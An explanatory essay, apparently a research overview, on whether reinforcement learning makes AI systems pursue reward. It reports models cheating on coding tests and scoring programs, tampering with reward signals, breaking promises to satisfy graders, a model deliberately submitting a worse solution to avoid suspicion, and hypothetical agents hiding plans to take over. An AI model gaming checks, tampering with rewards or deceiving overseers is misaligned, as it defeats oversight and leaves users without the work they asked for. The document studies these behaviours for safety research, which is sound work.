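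Someone later asked how likely it was that reinforcement learning produces an agent that maximizes reward. Bengio answered, "Right now, I would say not," and added that he did not know about systems one to five years away. The questioner then said that Cohen's results do not apply unless one assumes that the network already cares about reward. Bengio said that having something to maximize was the whole point of maximizing. When the questioner denied that reinforcement learning does this, Bengio said he did not understand and suggested that they continue in private.

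The questioner is unnamed in the transcript, but the exchange fits the one Turner described. Turner recalled a slide with the claim that reinforcement learning yields reward maximizers, and then a slide citing Cohen's paper. He later sent Bengio the 2022 essay, and Bengio disagreed with that too. This worried Turner because Bengio has considerable influence on AI policy. Turner did not want people to distrust a family of training methods because of words such as "reward" and "agent".

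The transcript gives some support to the suggestion that Bengio and Turner had misunderstood each other. Bengio, puzzled, asked whether reinforcement learning maximizes reward, which is easy to hear as a question about the method. But his first answer was about the resulting agent, and it was closer to Turner's view than Turner's account of the slides suggests.

Bengio's later writing is clearer about how a trained agent would behave. By 2024 he and Cohen had co-written a paper on preventing harm from AI agents, which is listed in Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, states that a trained agent keeps trying to maximize the rewards its training led it to expect, even if none arrive after release. That claim is about the trained policy, so Bengio and Turner did actually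 disagree by 2025 at the latest.

The 2025 paper compares such an agent to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish but, once it is a full-grown grizzly, can take the fish from its trainer. Similarly, an AI that understands computers may notice that each of its past successes ended with a high value in a certain memory location. The paper calls tampering with that location the uniquely "correct" way to generalize from training. It adds that the AI would have reason to hide this plan until it could safely take over, so the mere prospect of tampering would give it motives for deception and self-preservation.

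Unlike the bear, which wanted fish before anyone trained it, a network does not start out wanting numbers in memory. The hypothesis that reward comes from a memory location may well be the best explanation of the network's past rewards, but an agent that believes it still needs a reason to act on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* supplies that reason by describing the agent as "reward-motivated". Where the paper draws on Cohen and colleagues, it makes only the narrower claim that tampering is the optimal policy as measured by long-term reward. A few pages earlier, it cites the CoinRun agent, which ignored the coin that had earned its reward in training.

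Bengio and his colleagues use these arguments to recommend building AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. They also recommend it because they expect models that learn to imitate human writing to pick up human goals, including the wish to survive, and this could happen without any reinforcement learning.

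## Whether reward hacking refutes the claim

Cohen and Bengio were reasoning about agents that nobody had built yet. By 2025, the leading language models had begun to cheat on programming tasks, getting high scores for work they had not done, and people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all.

### High scores for work not done

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave several of them tasks in software development and AI research, and described the cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It looked most closely at o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers. o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and about 30 per cent on another, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring program in the second set. On one task it cheated in every run.

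Such behaviour predates language models. DeepMind (2020) had collected around 60 examples of what it called specification gaming, defined as satisfying the literal specification of an objective "without achieving the intended outcome". In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of racing. That agent had no concept of a race, so it could not have recognised its behaviour as cheating.

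o3 apparently did know. After it produced one plan for cheating, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was in line with the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. It still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. The problem has not gone away. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a later METR study in which an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole although its instructions ruled out cheating.

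A model that understands a request but ignores it to get a higher score behaves much as predicted by the older view that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers. Branwen wrote that language models do optimize reward, and that this is why Claude, Anthropic's model, cheats. Järviniemi, who had praised the essay, counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) as a real example of reward-seeking.

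Turner's 2022 definition seems to support the same conclusion. Suppose one of the tests is faulty, so that correct code earns no reward, while code written to pass the faulty test earns full reward without doing what the user wanted. A model that reliably writes code to pass the faulty test is choosing reward over the finished task, so it seems to be a reward optimizer.

METR was more careful, noting in a footnote that a model receives no reward for its scores on METR's evaluations. It took the cheating as evidence that the models had learned to cheat during training, where cheating raised their reward, and then kept cheating in the evaluations.

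Even that is only one possible explanation, according to *Confusion around the term reward hacking*. Training that rewarded only proper solutions might have made a model so persistent that it cheats when honest attempts fail. A model can also learn to cheat by imitation. *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 study, used a small environment in which a model could either solve a mathematical puzzle or manipulate the program that tests its answer. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to copy sample answers, the model could learn to cheat when only about 1 per cent of the samples showed cheating.

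### Turner's reply

In December 2025 Turner answered that people use "reward hacking" for two things. Specification gaming means finding an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of computing them. Reward optimization means trying to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. Turner wrote that his essay was only about reward optimization, and that what people had observed was "basically pure specification gaming". He blamed the word "reward" for the confusion. Dario Amodei and colleagues had defined "reward hacking" in 2016 to cover both, and Turner thought few people would have seen a conflict with his essay if everyone had said instead that models game their specifications.

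The 2022 essay supports Turner's reading, although he could appear to be changing the claim after the fact, especially as he admitted that he had drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions were wrong. The essay's main examples are a robot with access to its own reward button and a person choosing between pizza and the brain signal that pizza triggers. Specification gaming was also so well documented by then that denying it would have been odd.

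Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, had already made a similar reply about an OpenAI study of models that cheated during training. He agreed that the models were optimizing for something, such as passing the tests, but said they had not stated that they wanted to pass in order to make the reward signal high. OpenAI had run a monitor over the models' written reasoning to look for signs of self-awareness, including mentions of reward functions. The monitor flagged only a few hundred samples in the whole training run, and most were false alarms. One commenter agreed that this was far too little evidence to conclude that the models wanted reward, but added that it was too early to conclude that they wanted anything else.

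Turner's two categories can overlap, because specification gaming is a method and reward optimization is an aim. A model that writes the expected answers into its code in order to get reward does both. Turner accepts that an agent can optimize reward without tampering with anything, and that there are no experimental data on this. So even if all the cheating is specification gaming, we can't infer from that why the models do it.

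A model's written reasoning may not show whether it values reward for itself. Turner lists four things that a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X" could mean. The model may be using "reward" loosely for doing well, repeating a stereotype about AI from its pretraining text, treating reward as a means to another goal, or valuing reward for itself. His 2022 essay argued against only the last of these.

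The case of the wrong test also depends on what counts as the task. The cheating model gave up the task for reward if the task was to do what the user wanted, but completed it if the task was to make the tests pass. Turner now treats such cheating as an unintended way of completing the task, but his 2022 definition did not make this clear.

### Where tampering begins

Leo Gao's *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses finer categories, based on where the agent interferes. Suppose a camera photographs the office floor, a program turns each picture into a score, and the training program reads that score as the reward.

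| Gao's term | What the trash robot might do |
|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Spread the trash into a pattern that the program mistakes for carpet |
| Reward function input tampering | Cover the camera with a photograph of a clean floor |
| Reward function tampering | Change the program so that every picture gets full marks |
| Wireheading | Write a high number where the training program reads the reward |

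Gao uses "wireheading" more narrowly than most writers, who would apply it to all three kinds of tampering. In Gao's view, an agent that games a specification cares about the real world in the wrong way, while an agent that tampers does not care about it. An agent that directly writes in its own reward number comes about as close to maximizing reward as a real agent can.

Some actual cases are easy to place. A model that writes the expected answers into its code leaves the tests working as designed, so this is specification gaming. Others are less clear:

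- A model has to make a program run faster and interferes with the timer. One commenter on Turner's 2025 post thought this looked more like hacking the reward than gaming a specification. Another replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, much like a camera, which would make it input tampering.
- A model replaces the verdict of the program that marks its work. METR saw o3 do this. During training it would be tampering with the reward function, but in METR's evaluation there was no reward to tamper with.
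- A model knows that another model will grade its answer, so it adds a sentence saying that the answer deserves a high score. The grader is intact and the answer is its proper input, so this is specification gaming, although it seems closer to tampering if the sentence works by disabling the grader's judgment.

Describing what models do as "basically pure specification gaming" is therefore too strong, unless altering an evaluation's scoring program doesn't count as tampering. But where a model interferes is weak evidence about its goal, since a model that aims only to pass the evaluation has the same reason to alter the score as one that aims for reward.

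### Do models tamper when they can?

Turner's main evidence that reward hacking does not refute the claim is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic study. The researchers trained a version of Claude on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to modify its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

This result supports Turner's prediction that trained systems will not mainly pursue reward. A model that cared mainly about reward and understood the opportunity should have taken it nearly every time. But a 2024 model may often have failed to notice the opportunity, and the result provides little evidence about the much more capable models that followed.

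*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, used reinforcement learning to train language models in four environments with deliberate loopholes. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Some behaved safely only in situations that looked like tests, some overstated how sure they were of their answers, and some copied text to score better on an automatic measure. In the environment designed for reward tampering, the loophole was a score field that the model could change. Ordinary measures of performance sometimes stayed the same or improved while the cheating spread, so developers who watched only those measures would have missed it.

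The two studies are compatible. Anthropic's researchers tested whether gaming other tasks would lead a model to tamper with its reward, and found that it almost never did. In the ICML study, models could tamper during training and earn reward for it. Both results fit Pope's point that training strengthens only what an agent has tried.

The ICML study also bears on Turner's prediction because it shows that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to tamper, but it is weaker evidence that the models came to want reward. The researchers found that the learned exploits transferred to other settings in "structured but limited ways", whereas a model that wanted reward should exploit any loophole it recognised. Some exploits also passed to other models trained on the first model's output, and in several cases the exploits were harder to remove from a model that had learned them by reinforcement.

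### When correct rewards teach the wrong thing

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tested whether a model could learn to cheat even though training never rewarded cheating. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. They prompted it to pass the tests no matter what, and it cheated in 28 per cent of its answers. They then discarded every cheating answer, checking by hand and with a second model, and kept 146 honest ones. They fine-tuned the model on these without the prompt that had encouraged cheating.

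On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model cheated significantly more than before. When the researchers kept the prompt during fine-tuning, cheating fell, as one would expect. The difference probably comes from the reasoning that preceded the honest answers. Half of the reasoning samples mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent identified a test as wrong. Training without the prompt taught the model to think about the tests without being asked, and on new problems this thinking sometimes ended in cheating.

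The same data also increased cheating in the larger GPT-4o. It reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, but fine-tuning with the prompt left in reduced it more. The researchers did not think this mechanism explains why the leading models cheat, and they had tested it only on this kind of coding task. They had not tried training on the answers without the reasoning, which several commenters thought would show whether the reasoning was responsible.

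The result bears on Turner's claim that a reward function does not represent a goal. The selected answers all matched what the researchers wanted, yet training on them pushed the model in the opposite direction. The result has little bearing on the prediction, because the experiment did not test whether the model wanted reward.

Turner, who had suggested the idea behind the experiment, called the result a win for the view that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it, although he had corrected that wording in November 2022. One commenter made nearly the same point as his correction. The commenter accepted that training on a line of reasoning makes that reasoning more common, but noted that the gradient favours whatever change most easily produces the same text, and that this change need not reinforce the computation that originally produced it. Others objected that long before Turner's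 essay, researchers had worried about models earning reward for the wrong reasons. The experiment shows that the reasons matter, but theories other than Turner's also predict this.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more alarming side effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a model some knowledge of how to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were exploitable. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to coding tests, for example by pretending to share its developers' aims. When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but mostly did not misbehave in other ways.

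This also supports Turner's claim about reward functions, because the rewards were the same in both cases and a sentence in the prompt changed what the model learned from them. The study is ambiguous about the prediction. It shows that rewarding specification gaming can produce a model with harmful aims, but sabotage and deception outside training do not look like attempts to get reward.

The effect may not appear in every model. Commenting on nostalgebraist's *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* (2026), a researcher who had studied a training run at OpenAI reported running some of Anthropic's tests and finding no misaligned behaviour. Successful cheating stayed very rare throughout that run, so there may have been too little of it to produce the effect.

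None of these experiments bears on the claim about definitions.

### What Turner withdrew, and what he now predicts

Turner did withdraw one argument. In 2022 he argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training to become a system's main goal, and that a system would not yet know about reward at that stage. He now accepts that this argument does not hold for language models, and wrote that he did not understand them well enough in 2022 to realise it.

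Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. First, pretraining text contains the stereotype that clever AI systems always seek reward, and a model that comes to see itself as such a system may act that way. Second, language models are easier to steer than he expected, so he thinks developers could make one prioritize reward by telling it to or by training it on examples. Third, a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen any thoughts it has about reward. The second reason matters only if somebody sets out to build a reward optimizer, but the other two could lead a model to optimize reward without anyone intending it.

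He still predicts that nobody will train a system with reinforcement learning and find that it has spontaneously become a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication would have to show a system that meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, it takes a higher reward signal without the finished task over the finished task without a higher signal, more than 70 per cent of the time and across diverse tasks.
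2. This behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward, and does not merely game the specification.

His other prediction separates the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of stories about AI. It fails only if the main prediction fails and there is also evidence that the stories were not responsible. Researchers could provide that evidence by repeating the result on a model trained without text about AI, by removing the stereotype of the badly behaved AI from the model and showing that the result persists, or by credibly tracing the result to reinforcement learning alone.

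o3 does not meet these conditions. It cheated in 70 per cent of runs on one version of one task, but in fewer than 1 per cent on METR's broader set, and its aim was unclear. The third condition also makes the prediction easier to defend than the claim behind it. Suppose a model flatters its graders purely because it wants reward, and never tampers with anything or deceives anyone. Turner's own account would call this reward optimization, but it would not count against his prediction.

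### Is the distinction too narrow to matter?

Many commenters on the 2025 post accepted Turner's distinction but doubted that it made much practical difference. One thought that o3 did not want reward in the full sense and would probably not seize its reward signal if it could, but believed that it wanted to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, and that to achieve this it would do things nobody had rewarded in training. If later models went further in this direction, reinforcement learning could become unsafe for much the same reasons as if it produced pure reward optimizers.

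Another commenter asked how anyone should plan differently for a model that wants reward and a model that wants whatever an untampered grader would score highly. The two will act alike except in the rare case where they can overwrite the reward number, and after release there will presumably be no number to overwrite. A third participant answered that the difference changes what developers should work on. If developers could be confident that a model wanted reward, they would not need to worry about it learning some unintended goal, and protecting the reward process would become more important. This participant also expected the first human-level AI systems to keep learning after release, so there would still be a reward to seize.

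*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) likewise argues that the two problems have different remedies. Developers can reduce specification gaming by describing the task better, but to prevent wireheading they must build systems that cannot gain control of their reward. In the Anthropic and perfect-labels experiments, however, a better description of the task would not by itself have fixed what the models learned from training.

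The distinction also affects what developers can detect. Alex Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, separates habits such as hard-coding answers to faulty tests from the pursuit of reward. Mallen suspects that habits are less dangerous, because they involve less ambition and may not persist in unfamiliar circumstances. A model that pursues reward within an episode could eventually have reason to take power from people if the episode were long enough. But Mallen expects developers to notice such a model before then, because it should reveal its aim when they honestly offer it control of its reward, though it might not believe the offer.

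Specification gaming can be more than a habit, though. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) distinguishes odd tricks that fit one reward function from cheating that generalizes because it is the best way to get reward. The essay considers reward hacking the first kind of misalignment that could be seriously dangerous. A model that learned to cheat in this general way could do much of what people feared from a reward optimizer, even if it never tampered with its reward signal.

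So the critics are right that Turner's distinction does not make current models safe. It is most useful for predicting what a model will do when circumstances change. Nostalgebraist argues that much of the bad behaviour people see in everyday use is reflex left over from training. A model told that its user dislikes a certain style will agree and then keep using it, which makes no sense if it is trying to please the user or even to fool a careless grader. The researcher who had studied the OpenAI run replied that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. Nostalgebraist accepted this but maintained that reflexes and adaptation appear in different contexts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for such adaptation directly by changing what models believed about their graders.

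## Measuring whether language models follow what they believe is rewarded

A model that adapts its writing style to its grader will change that style when its beliefs about the grader change, while a model that writes that way out of reflex will not. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to test saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from several points in its training. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

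### A wider category than Turner's

They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader can be whatever assigns reward in training, a program that scores a test, or a monitor that checks the model's behaviour after release. A model can therefore be reward-seeking even when nothing is assigning it reward. It can also be reward-seeking only in some settings, for instance on coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

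A reward optimizer, in Turner's sense, gives up the finished task to get reward. A reward-seeker may never face that choice and may never cheat, because a grader that rewards good work gives it a reason to do good work. A coding model that switches off difficult tests out of habit is reward hacking, but it is not reward-seeking if it isn't thinking about a grader. Reasoning about oversight, which some researchers call metagaming, is distinct from both, because a model may work out that somebody is probably testing it and then do what it would have done anyway.

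The definition doesn't specify why a model wants to satisfy its grader. In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished between models that want reward for its own sake and models that want it as a means, for example to stop training from changing their goals. Both will try to satisfy a grader that has power over them. If the grader loses that power, a model that wanted reward only as a means has no reason to keep satisfying it.

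Fitness-seekers have no such further aim, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that their goals could still differ. One might seek a high reward for the current episode. Another might seek only to have its present action reinforced, which depends on the rewards that follow that action. The two behave identically when a model receives a single reward at the end of an episode, as language models usually do. But a model that cares about one action at a time might be safer, because it could hardly take power from people in a single action. A third kind seeks to influence what the AI does after release, and will give up reward to do so. Mallen worries that developers who notice reward-seekers and train them away could end up with this third kind, which is harder to notice.

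### Why not just read the reasoning?

A model's written reasoning sometimes seems to reveal its motive. In one test, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Højmark and colleagues picked that transcript by hand, and most transcripts are less clear. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model acted for the grader without mentioning it in its reasoning. Long reasoning also tends to cover many considerations, and a reader cannot tell which of them produced the action. To find out, one has to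 know what the model would have done with a different belief about the grader.

The easiest way to change the belief is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. The researchers tried this too, and found that models often ignored the statement unless the prompt also told them to think about it. A capable model may also assume the statement is a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. Its stated motive was reward, but the measurement would count it as loyal to users.

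The prompt method found reward-seeking in both early and late checkpoints, but no increase between them, and on many comparisons a decrease. The researchers concluded that the method could not rank checkpoints, partly because they expected reward-seeking to grow during training. That is a weak reason to reject the measurement, because the question was whether reward-seeking grows. Their better reasons were that the late checkpoint was generally worse at following prompt instructions, which would reduce its response to any stated preference, and that it reasoned more about being tested.

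### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Their main method, synthetic document finetuning, gives a model a false belief by training it to predict the text of documents in which the belief is true, rather than by stating it in the prompt. Another language model writes about 4,600 documents for each belief, including news articles, academic papers and office memos. In one, a screencast script, solutions in a certain style pass 96 per cent of the grader's quality checks. In another, a speaker at a staff meeting quotes OpenAI's chief executive as calling double quotation marks "a commitment". The documents describe what somebody rewards or prefers, but never an AI acting on that information, because the model might copy the behaviour.

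The preferences concern choices that do not affect whether a program works. For example, Python lets a programmer put text in single or double quotation marks.

In early experiments, the researchers implanted one preference at a time, and the results were uninterpretable. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required a certain way of building lists. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with European law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help its user could infer that users probably like double quotes because the grader rewards them.

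The solution was to implant two opposing preferences. In one copy of the model, the documents describe a grader that prefers double quotes and users who prefer single ones. In a second copy, the preferences are the other way round. The grader gap is the difference between the copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a style, such as double quotes, and $\neg f$ is its opposite. $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the opposing authority, in this case users. $R$ is the share of a copy's answers that have style $f$. With invented figures, three models might produce these results:

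| What the model does | Double quotes when the grader wants them and users don't | Double quotes when users want them and the grader doesn't | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Mostly follows users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Prefers double quotes regardless | 90% | 90% | 0 |

A model that already uses a style 95 per cent of the time cannot use it much more, so the researchers compare log-odds when averaging over several styles. The log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of the time the model uses the style. On that scale, the first model's gap is 1.39 − (−0.85) = 2.24.

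The gap measures how strongly the grader influences a model relative to someone or something else. The researchers therefore compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law that they expected to have little influence. They also compared these three with one another.

### The grader's pull during o3's training

The o3 checkpoints came from a training run that focused on capability and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues made 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, from early to late in the run, with one copy for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

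On average across tasks, the grader gained on all three opponents between the early and late checkpoints, and the estimated probability that the gain was real rounds to 100 per cent in each case. The pairs without the grader changed much less. The gain was clearest on short Python exercises. On tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the grader had gained on users was only 17 per cent, so its lead over them probably shrank.

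They also checked other explanations for the increase. The late checkpoint reasons at greater length, but the increase remained when they compared answers of similar length. The late checkpoint also mentions the implanted preferences more often. When they counted only answers whose reasoning recalled those preferences correctly, the average increase remained, although this left very few of the early checkpoint's answers. When asked directly, all four checkpoints identified what the grader was supposed to prefer with almost perfect accuracy.

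On the four types of task where the researchers counted mentions of preferences, the models' reasoning almost always referred to the grader's preference and hardly ever to anyone else's. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader wants single quotes, but not that the leadership wants double quotes. A model that recalls only the grader's preference has not knowingly sided with the grader against its developer. It might even assume that the developer also wants single quotes, an inference the researchers included the opposing authority to rule out. Still, a model that thinks of its grader before anyone else when writing routine code fits the definition of reward-seeking well.

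### Breaking a promise

The conflict was harder to overlook in a test of honesty, where the model needed a restricted tool to finish a coding task. To get the necessary permissions, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. It could then finish the task only by breaking that promise.

For this test, the documents described either a grader that rewards finishing at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. The two checkpoints broke the promise at these rates:

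| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In at least one run, the late checkpoint's reasoning included both the fact that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and the prediction that the grader would run tests an honest answer would fail. The checkpoint then made the promise and broke it.

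The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it saw the documents behind the 87 per cent figure, so those documents did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, lowering the rate to 9 per cent. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because both made honesty more prominent. A developer who saw only the 9 per cent figure might conclude that the late checkpoint was honest, when its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

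In a second test, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. Changing the belief again made little difference to the early checkpoint and a large difference to the late one.

### Models trained to cheat

Nobody knows in advance how reward-seeking o3 is, so the researchers also tested the method on models whose aims they thought they knew. They trained three versions of OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three types of task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model had leaned further that way, so the training had weakened this tendency but not reversed it.

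Mallen's colleagues at Redwood had separately used reinforcement learning to train two models on coding tasks, and both learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version, using two ways of building a list in Python. Averaged over the three opponents, the grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Redwood already had the impression that the gpt-oss model had internalized its training more.

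The documents did not mention editing tests. Training that rewarded one kind of cheating had made the gpt-oss model much more responsive to a grader's supposed preference about how to build lists, so the model had learned more than that one way to cheat. When the researchers asked it simple questions about what it had learned from the documents, about a quarter of its replies contained no usable answer. It had often tried to look up graders' preferences in a code repository or on the web, but it had access to neither.

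The researchers expected cheating models to seek reward, so they take these results as a sign that the method works. They also take them as a sign that rewarding cheating increases reward-seeking. The second conclusion assumes that the method works, so the same results cannot fully support both. Redwood's independent impression helps, but it covers only two models.

The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b shows that a finished model already favoured the grader before anyone trained it to cheat. The o3 checkpoints were intermediate products without safety training, so they do not show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave.

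### How far the measurement can be trusted

The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers also made only one copy for each combination of beliefs and style. When they repeated one combination five times on a smaller model, using largely the same documents, the rates differed by at most six points, which is small compared with the main effects.

A more basic worry is that training a model on thousands of invented documents may have changed more than the intended belief. The researchers did not check for this by comparing the copies with the originals on a broad range of unrelated tasks. The worry is less of a problem for comparisons between checkpoints, because every checkpoint received the same documents.

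Models might also realise that a planted belief is false. In a search of about 80,000 answers, the researchers found one in which a model questioned whether the information about graders was a red herring. The search could detect only written doubts, and more capable models may be better at noticing planted beliefs.

### Is this what Turner said would not happen?

Breaking the promise, even at a rate of 87 per cent, does not make the model a reward optimizer under Turner's definition. The model still finishes the task and expects a reward for it, so finishing the task and getting the reward never conflict. They don't conflict in the tests of coding style either, since the code works in both styles.

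The request for an odd number comes closer to refuting Turner's prediction, because the model fails to do what the user asked in order to satisfy a grader. But the results do not refute it. That would require actions aimed at the grader in more than 70 per cent of transcripts, and the two checkpoints took such actions in at most 42 per cent across the tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. It would also require an attempt to influence the reward signal itself. The checkpoints sometimes looked for the scoring program and read it, in up to a third of runs on some tests, but reading the program is not tampering with it.

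Christiano and Cotra expected training to favour models that work out what their graders want. The study could easily have failed to find this tendency, but it did find it, and the tendency grew during ordinary reinforcement learning. The result is a problem for anyone who took Turner's essay to mean that trained models will not act on beliefs about reward.

The same method could test Turner's claim more directly. Researchers could implant the belief that a grader gives full marks to an empty file, while users want a working program. A model that then handed in empty files would be choosing reward over the task. To find out whether it wanted reward for its own sake, they could add documents saying that nobody uses the scores to train or select models any more. A model that wanted reward only as a means to something else would then have no reason to keep handing in empty files. The test would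 still work only if the model believed the documents.

### What system cards report about awareness of graders

Developers have looked for related signs in their own models and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic described one case in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might have made people suspicious.

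Other figures measure awareness of the grader that the model does not express. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. For the next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Digital Applied (2026) reports about 24 per cent, including 6 per cent in which the model was exploiting the grader. The 24 per cent covers only coding environments where the grader was especially easy to exploit, while the 5 per cent comes from a broader sample, so the difference does not show an increase between models. Within the training of Fable 5, however, unspoken reasoning about graders became more common.

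Anthropic (2026) found that this awareness was mostly passive. The model usually just seemed to believe that somebody would grade its work, and only sometimes acted to satisfy the grader it imagined. To see whether the awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed the corresponding activity inside the network. The model then earned less reward in those environments and showed fewer of the habits that the researchers thought graders encouraged. Most of these habits concerned style and presentation, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. The same activity was also weaker in ordinary use than in training.

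This result is milder than the one from o3, but the experiments differ. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and Anthropic's researchers reduced their model's awareness of a grader without changing what it believed the grader wanted. A model that learned to be honest because honesty earned reward might stay honest out of habit when not thinking about a grader, but still lie if it came to believe the grader preferred lies.

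## What the dispute revealed about unstated assumptions

In 2022 several researchers told Turner that his main point was right and that they had already published it. Chris van Merwijk commented on *Reward is not the optimization target* that its basic idea was entirely contained in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper he had written with Evan Hubinger and others. Hubinger added that the 2019 paper had been very explicit that nobody knew how to get an agent to actually optimize for a given reward function, and that most serious alignment researchers had since understood the distinction. Richard Ngo recognised a change of mind he had also had and had tried to explain in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where he wrote that an objective function does not define an agent's motivations, but that samples drawn from the function shape them.

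Ngo accepted the central claim but disagreed with most of the essay. Much disagreement of this kind came from premises neither side had stated.

### What was already in print

Vladimir Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* is the plainest of the earlier statements. Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, adapted the essay from a talk he gave that year. His main distinction is between something that has been optimized for a purpose and something that is itself optimizing for that purpose. Engineers have optimized bottle caps to keep liquid in, but a bottle cap does not pursue anything. People also do not pursue the replication that evolution optimized them for. If they did, Mikulik points out, donating eggs and sperm would be far more common.

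Mikulik anticipated the CoinRun result. He imagined an agent that learns to reach red exit doors in mazes and then, in new mazes with blue exits, skilfully seeks out red objects. He expected a trained agent's goal to differ from its reward by default.

Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, also from 2019, has a section on why reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents. Drexler treats rewards as signals that guide training and says they are not equivalent to utility functions. After a commenter quoted the section, Turner conceded that Drexler had made these points well before he did.

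By 2019 other people had published some version of each of Turner's three claims, but Turner went further in places. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, he wrote that trained agents probably won't try to strongly optimize any reward signal, whereas Mikulik had left open what they would pursue. Turner's argument from goal preservation also led him to the opposite of the 2019 paper's prediction.

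Mikulik's essay also has a hidden assumption. He argued that a policy cannot be pursuing its reward function because the policy has no direct access to that function, but an agent can want something it never observes. Sam Ringer drew nearly the same inference three years later, and it fails for the same reason. One reader asked Mikulik what would happen if the agent did observe its reward, and imagined people with a small light in the corner of their vision that came on whenever they did something to increase the number or fitness of their descendants. The light would help them judge which plans were promising, but they might also come to care about the light itself, and only later find out that it was the output of some physical calculation.

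### Agreeing when asked

Turner did not think earlier publications settled whether people had understood the point, because he kept meeting researchers who accepted it when asked but then reasoned as if they didn't. He wrote that an unnamed senior researcher had made this mistake when predicting the result of a training scenario, and had acknowledged it. He wrote that another had made the same mistake some time after discussing the essay with him. A third researcher wrote in the comments that they also often had to explain the point. In their experience, people understood it but had not applied it to the rest of their thinking about alignment.

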